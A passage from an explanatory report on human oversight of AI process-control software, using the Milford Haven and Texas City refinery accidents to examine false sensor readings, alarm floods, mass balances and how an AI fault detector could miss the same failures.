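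The acceptance rate is especially easy to misread. Suppose three coordinators each review all 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from the earlier example, in which the software gets 50 wrong.

| Coordinator | Recommendations accepted | Wrong ones overruled | Right ones overruled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines each case | 951 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Overrules 5% at random | 950 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
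| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The careful coordinator and the random one accept almost the same number, but the random one leaves more than twice as many errors. An acceptance rate of 100% could mean that the software is perfect or that nobody is checking it.

The share of overrides later judged correct distinguishes these two coordinators, at 61% and 5%, but it rewards excessive caution. Someone who overrules only the two most obvious errors would score 100% and leave 48 others in place. A random audit of 100 accepted recommendations would find about two errors for the careful coordinator and about five for the one who overruled only two.

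It is often hard to tell afterwards whether an override was correct, because nobody sees what the rejected action would have done. If an operator in Yokkaichi had stopped the AI and the column had stayed stable, that would not show that the AI's unusual valve movement would have failed. A simulator can estimate what would have happened if it models the fault correctly. On the moulding line, the coordinator can get a firmer answer by weighing the housings and recording the cause the inspection confirmed.

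## Accident investigations

The two refineries in this section, Milford Haven in Wales and Texas City in the US, used conventional automation. Their accidents show what can happen when automatic equipment leaves people to work out a problem from false readings, but not how accurate AI is. The investigators also had far better evidence than a supplier's press release offers. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on Texas City, draws on 370 interviews, instrument tests and control-system data from five years of earlier start-ups.

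### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery. Afterwards, pumps sent liquid hydrocarbons into a distillation tower for several hours while its bottom outlet was shut. The tower filled, and the excess went into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A vessel there, called a knock-out drum, catches liquid before it reaches the flame. The drum's outlet pipe failed, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

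*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists among the main failings a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators did not realise that the outlet was shut. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the readings for the tower's level and outflow were also wrong. Köhle and colleagues simulated a similar silent fault, in which a conveyor signalled success without moving. A control system may display the command it sent to a valve rather than the valve's true position, so an orchestrator would need a second measurement, such as the flow further downstream, to confirm that the valve is open.

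In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. At ten seconds per alarm, one person would have needed about 46 minutes to deal with them all. Even if two operators had shared them equally, each would have received 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. Ranking the alarms by urgency might have helped, as coloured alarms seemed to do in the formaldehyde plant experiment, but it would not have corrected a false reading of a valve's position.

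The control screens made the fault harder to find because they showed the unit in separate, detailed sections without an overview. The system did not compare how much liquid was entering the tower with how much was leaving, and the operators did not know how to do that calculation themselves.

The regulator recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish, limit alarms to a number that an operator can monitor, and not let the plant's ultimate safety depend on someone's response to an alarm. The alarm standards that followed cover much of this. The regulator also recommended displays that give an overview of the process and, where appropriate, compare inflow with outflow, and automatic devices to stop a tower from overfilling. It addressed these lessons to the British refining industry, including BP, which owned the Texas refinery where a similar accident happened less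 than 11 years later.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005 BP was restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower was 52 metres tall, but the start-up procedure called for only about two metres of liquid at the bottom. A level transmitter measured the liquid level within a 1.5-metre range in the bottom 2.7 metres, so the operators had no measurement above that range.

The night shift filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%. The liquid was then about four metres deep, already above the instrument's range. At 9:51 a.m. the day shift resumed pumping with the outlet valve shut. The table compares the transmitter's readings with the levels investigators calculated.

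| Time | Transmitter reading | Height shown by the reading | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Ten minutes after the last reading, liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower. The pipe ran down to three relief valves 45 metres below, and the weight of the liquid forced them open. In six minutes, about 196,500 litres flowed towards a drum whose stack was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20 p.m., most likely after an idling pickup truck ignited it. Fifteen contractors working in or near temporary trailers died, and 180 other people were injured. BP had placed some of the trailers as close as 37 metres to the drum.

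The transmitter was a displacer type, which measures how strongly the liquid pushes up on a solid body inside it. Once the liquid covers that body completely, adding more makes almost no difference, and the reading depends on the liquid's density. Hot liquid is less dense and pushes less, so the reading dropped as a furnace heated the tower. The instrument was also incorrectly calibrated. The board operator, who worked at the control screens, expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right.

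Neither high-level alarm helped. One sounded at 3:09 a.m., when the transmitter's reading reached 72%, and stayed on until the explosion more than ten hours later. Operators were used to this, because the tower had spent over 50 hours above that alarm limit during its last 19 start-ups. The other alarm had its own switch and should have sounded at about 78% but never did. Nobody on the night shift noticed, and operations staff did not know at what level it was supposed to sound. The day shift's board operator then took its silence as confirmation that the level had fallen.

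The shift change removed another chance to find the mistake. The operator who had filled the tower left about an hour early, so the incoming board operator spoke to a colleague who had been running other equipment. The logbook entry read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ("Raff" was short for raffinate, the liquid in the tower.) The day operator concluded from this that the night shift had filled only the tower, when it had also filled the pipes and heat exchangers. There was also a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, and the board operator, believing he had instructions not to send the heavy liquid to storage, closed the outlet valve.

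### What a mass balance would have shown

A mass balance compares what enters a vessel with what leaves it. For a tower with straight sides, and ignoring changes in density,

level = starting level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ cross-sectional area.

The feed was about 20,000 barrels a day, or 132 cubic metres an hour, and each metre of the tower held about 11.3 cubic metres. With the outlet shut, the level would rise by about 11.7 metres an hour. If the feed rate stayed constant from 9:51 to 11:16, the level would rise 16.6 metres, from four metres to about 20.6. The investigators' figure for 11:16 is 20 metres. For later times, this calculation would give levels that are too low, because heat expanded the liquid.

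The operators had less accurate information than this. They thought the starting level was about 2.7 metres, and the control system wrongly showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower. But even with both errors, the balance would have given a level of about 7.4 metres after half an hour, far above the transmitter's range and almost three hours before the tower overflowed. The board operator also knew the outlet valve was shut, so the reading of flow through it was itself an anomaly.

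Because of the poor handover, he might still have assumed that the missing liquid was filling empty pipes and heat exchangers. That would have become harder to believe as the morning went on, because by 11:50 more than 200 cubic metres would have been unaccounted for, over a third of the tower's volume.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's procedure did not tell operators to calculate a mass balance or explain how. The control system did not calculate one either, and it displayed the inflow and outflow on separate screens. A computer could do this calculation every few seconds, so an orchestrator would not need advanced AI for it.

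A mass balance would have been much less useful at Milford Haven, where the outflow reading was wrong. If a faulty meter shows as much liquid leaving as entering, the calculated level never changes. Small errors also accumulate. At Texas City, a 2% error in the feed meter would shift the calculated level by about 5.6 metres a day. The method therefore works well over a few hours but needs regular correction from a reliable level measurement.

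### How an AI detector could miss the same fault

At Texas City, the level display, one of the high-level alarms and the automatic control of the outlet valve all depended on the same transmitter. An AI detector that read only that transmitter would have added no new information. The reading it received would have fallen from 97% towards the procedure's target of 50%, which looks like a process returning to normal.

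Training the detector on past start-ups could have made this worse. In 15 of the 19 start-ups on record, including the last, the level rose beyond the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. BP had not treated any of the earlier 18 as abnormal. If engineers had used them as examples of normal operation, the detector would have learned to classify a nearly full reading as normal.

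A detector that also read the inflow and outflow would have had the necessary data, but might not have used it correctly. Basic principal component analysis compares readings taken at the same moment. The level in a tower depends on how much liquid has built up over hours, so the same inflow can be normal at almost any level. Engineers would need to include the running mass balance as a separate variable, or use a model that also uses earlier readings.

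Even with the faulty transmitter, an automatic controller would probably have opened the outlet valve and let liquid out. The start-up procedure required the valve to be in automatic mode with a target of 50%, and every reading in the table is above 50%. The operators kept the valve under manual control because the level often swung widely during start-up, and they feared that losing the liquid at the bottom would damage the furnace. BP had not trained them on the danger of a high level. Giving control to a person when a process becomes unstable can therefore remove a safeguard if that person knows only some of the risks.

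### Comparing the two hand-offs

| What failed | Milford Haven | Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | False readings for valve position, level and outflow | False readings for level and outflow, and a gauge glass too dirty to read |
| Alarm design | 275 alarms in 11 minutes | One alarm on for ten hours, another silent |
| Diagnosis | Operators did not realise the outlet was shut | Operators blamed overheating or trapped gas for the high pressure |
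| Time | Hours to find the fault, then an alarm flood | Over three hours to find the fault, then six minutes |
| Authority to stop | Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down | BP started the unit with known instrument faults and had no limit for a high level |
| Staffing | Not one of the regulator's main findings, which concern emergency training and procedures | One board operator for three units, with no experienced supervisor after 10:47 a.m. |

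Both refineries would have passed a simple version of the time test, because shutting off the feed takes minutes and the operators had hours. But the test assumes that someone detects the fault, and false readings prevented that in both cases. A plant should therefore repeat the test with its main sensor giving a wrong but plausible value, and ask what else would alert the coordinator.

At Texas City, the best clue the operators had was rising pressure, caused by liquid compressing the gas left in the tower. They attributed it to overheating, which had often raised the pressure in earlier start-ups. Shortly after 12:40 p.m. they opened a valve to relieve the pressure, and it fell, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis. An orchestrator could make the same mistake if it counts a correction as successful whenever the symptom disappears.

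A person who takes over late can also make matters worse. At Texas City, the operators opened the outlet valve, and liquid began to leave the tower at 12:59 p.m. This would have been the right action in the morning, but by early afternoon the outgoing liquid was hot, and it warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The tower's contents expanded faster, and the tower overflowed 15 minutes later, even though the total amount of liquid inside had started to fall.

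The same danger also appeared in 2022 at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio. According to AIHA's *CSB* (2024), an American industrial hygiene association's summary of an official report, operators responding to a process upset made decisions that caused liquid to overfill a vessel that normally held only vapour. When they drained the vessel, its contents formed a vapour cloud that ignited and killed two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) referred to this accident in a digest on the Texas City explosion of two decades earlier.

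Authority to stop a process depended partly on rules. At Texas City, BP's list of safe operating limits did not include a high level in the tower, so operators had no defined level at which they had to stop the feed. They cut the fuel to the furnace seconds before the explosion but never stopped the feed. Managers had also missed earlier chances to prevent the start-up. Staff had reported the faulty transmitter, but supervisors postponed the repair. The day before the accident, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking alarms because there was no time. At a meeting on the morning of the accident, the shift director understood that the start-up would not go ahead, but nobody told the operators.

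Staffing made an error more likely. BP had calculated that running the three units normally would take one person about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, which left an hour and a half for a start-up. Earlier staffing reviews had recommended a second board operator. The operator on duty had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and slept five to six hours a night. The investigators estimated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep, and concluded that fatigue probably contributed. In the hand-off rule, such conditions raise the chance that the coordinator will be wrong, so a plant should not base its estimate of that chance on a rested coordinator watching one machine.

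### Hindsight and missing successes

Accident reports can make a fault look more obvious than it was, because investigators know the outcome. At Texas City, they calculated the true liquid level afterwards, a figure nobody in the control room had. The operators also could not know which of many odd readings would turn out to matter.

Investigators also disagree about causes. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP's final report emphasized its staff's failure to follow established policies and procedures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board agreed that the crew had departed from the procedure, but found that earlier crews had often done the same because the procedure was out of date and did not address known problems. The Board put more weight on budget cuts, training, maintenance and staffing. The cause investigators emphasize affects the remedy, since retraining one crew would have left the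 next with the same faulty instruments. It also affects who is blamed, which is Elish's concern about moral crumple zones.

Disasters are an unrepresentative sample as well. The liquid level had exceeded the transmitter's range in at least 14 earlier start-ups without an explosion, so that mistake alone does not explain the accident. Larger collections of accidents don't solve this problem. The distillation expert Henry Kister reviewed 900 cases of tower malfunctions and found that half of those at the base of a tower involved a high liquid level. His review shows where towers tend to fail, but not how often a high level causes harm.

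The most important number missing from accident files is how often people step in successfully. If operators at plant A mishandled two of 1,000 dangerous upsets and those at plant B mishandled two of ten, the files would show two failures at each plant, although plant B's failure rate is 100 times higher.

Successes sometimes leave a record. In August 2004, liquid overfilled the drum of another unit at Texas City and escaped from its stack. The drum's high-level alarm failed, but a separate gas detector sounded, and staff sprayed the area with water before the unit was shut down. This is useful evidence for independent sensors, but BP did not investigate such events consistently. BP and its predecessor investigated only three of the eight earlier serious incidents involving the drum that overflowed in 2005. A plant that wants to know whether its hand-offs work should record the cases its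 coordinators catch as carefully as those they miss.

### No official report yet on an AI-related factory accident

Official investigators do not appear to have published any report in 2025 or 2026 that names AI advice or an AI agent as a cause of a manufacturing accident. This is weak evidence that the technology is safe, partly because few plants let AI agents control physical equipment.

Investigations also take a long time. The final report came 21 months after the Ohio fire, two years after the Texas City explosion and about three years after Milford Haven. If an orchestrator had contributed to an accident in early 2026, the official report might not appear until 2028.

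Many failures would never lead to an official investigation. A wrong pressure setting that ruins a day's production is a matter for the plant and its customers. In a serious accident, investigators might trace the immediate cause to a valve or an operator and learn about the software's advice only if the plant had kept a record of it. The company might also describe the software as just part of the control system.

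Even complete reporting would not settle the question while few plants use such software. A short record without accidents, like the trouble-free year at Yokkaichi, is weak evidence about rare failures.
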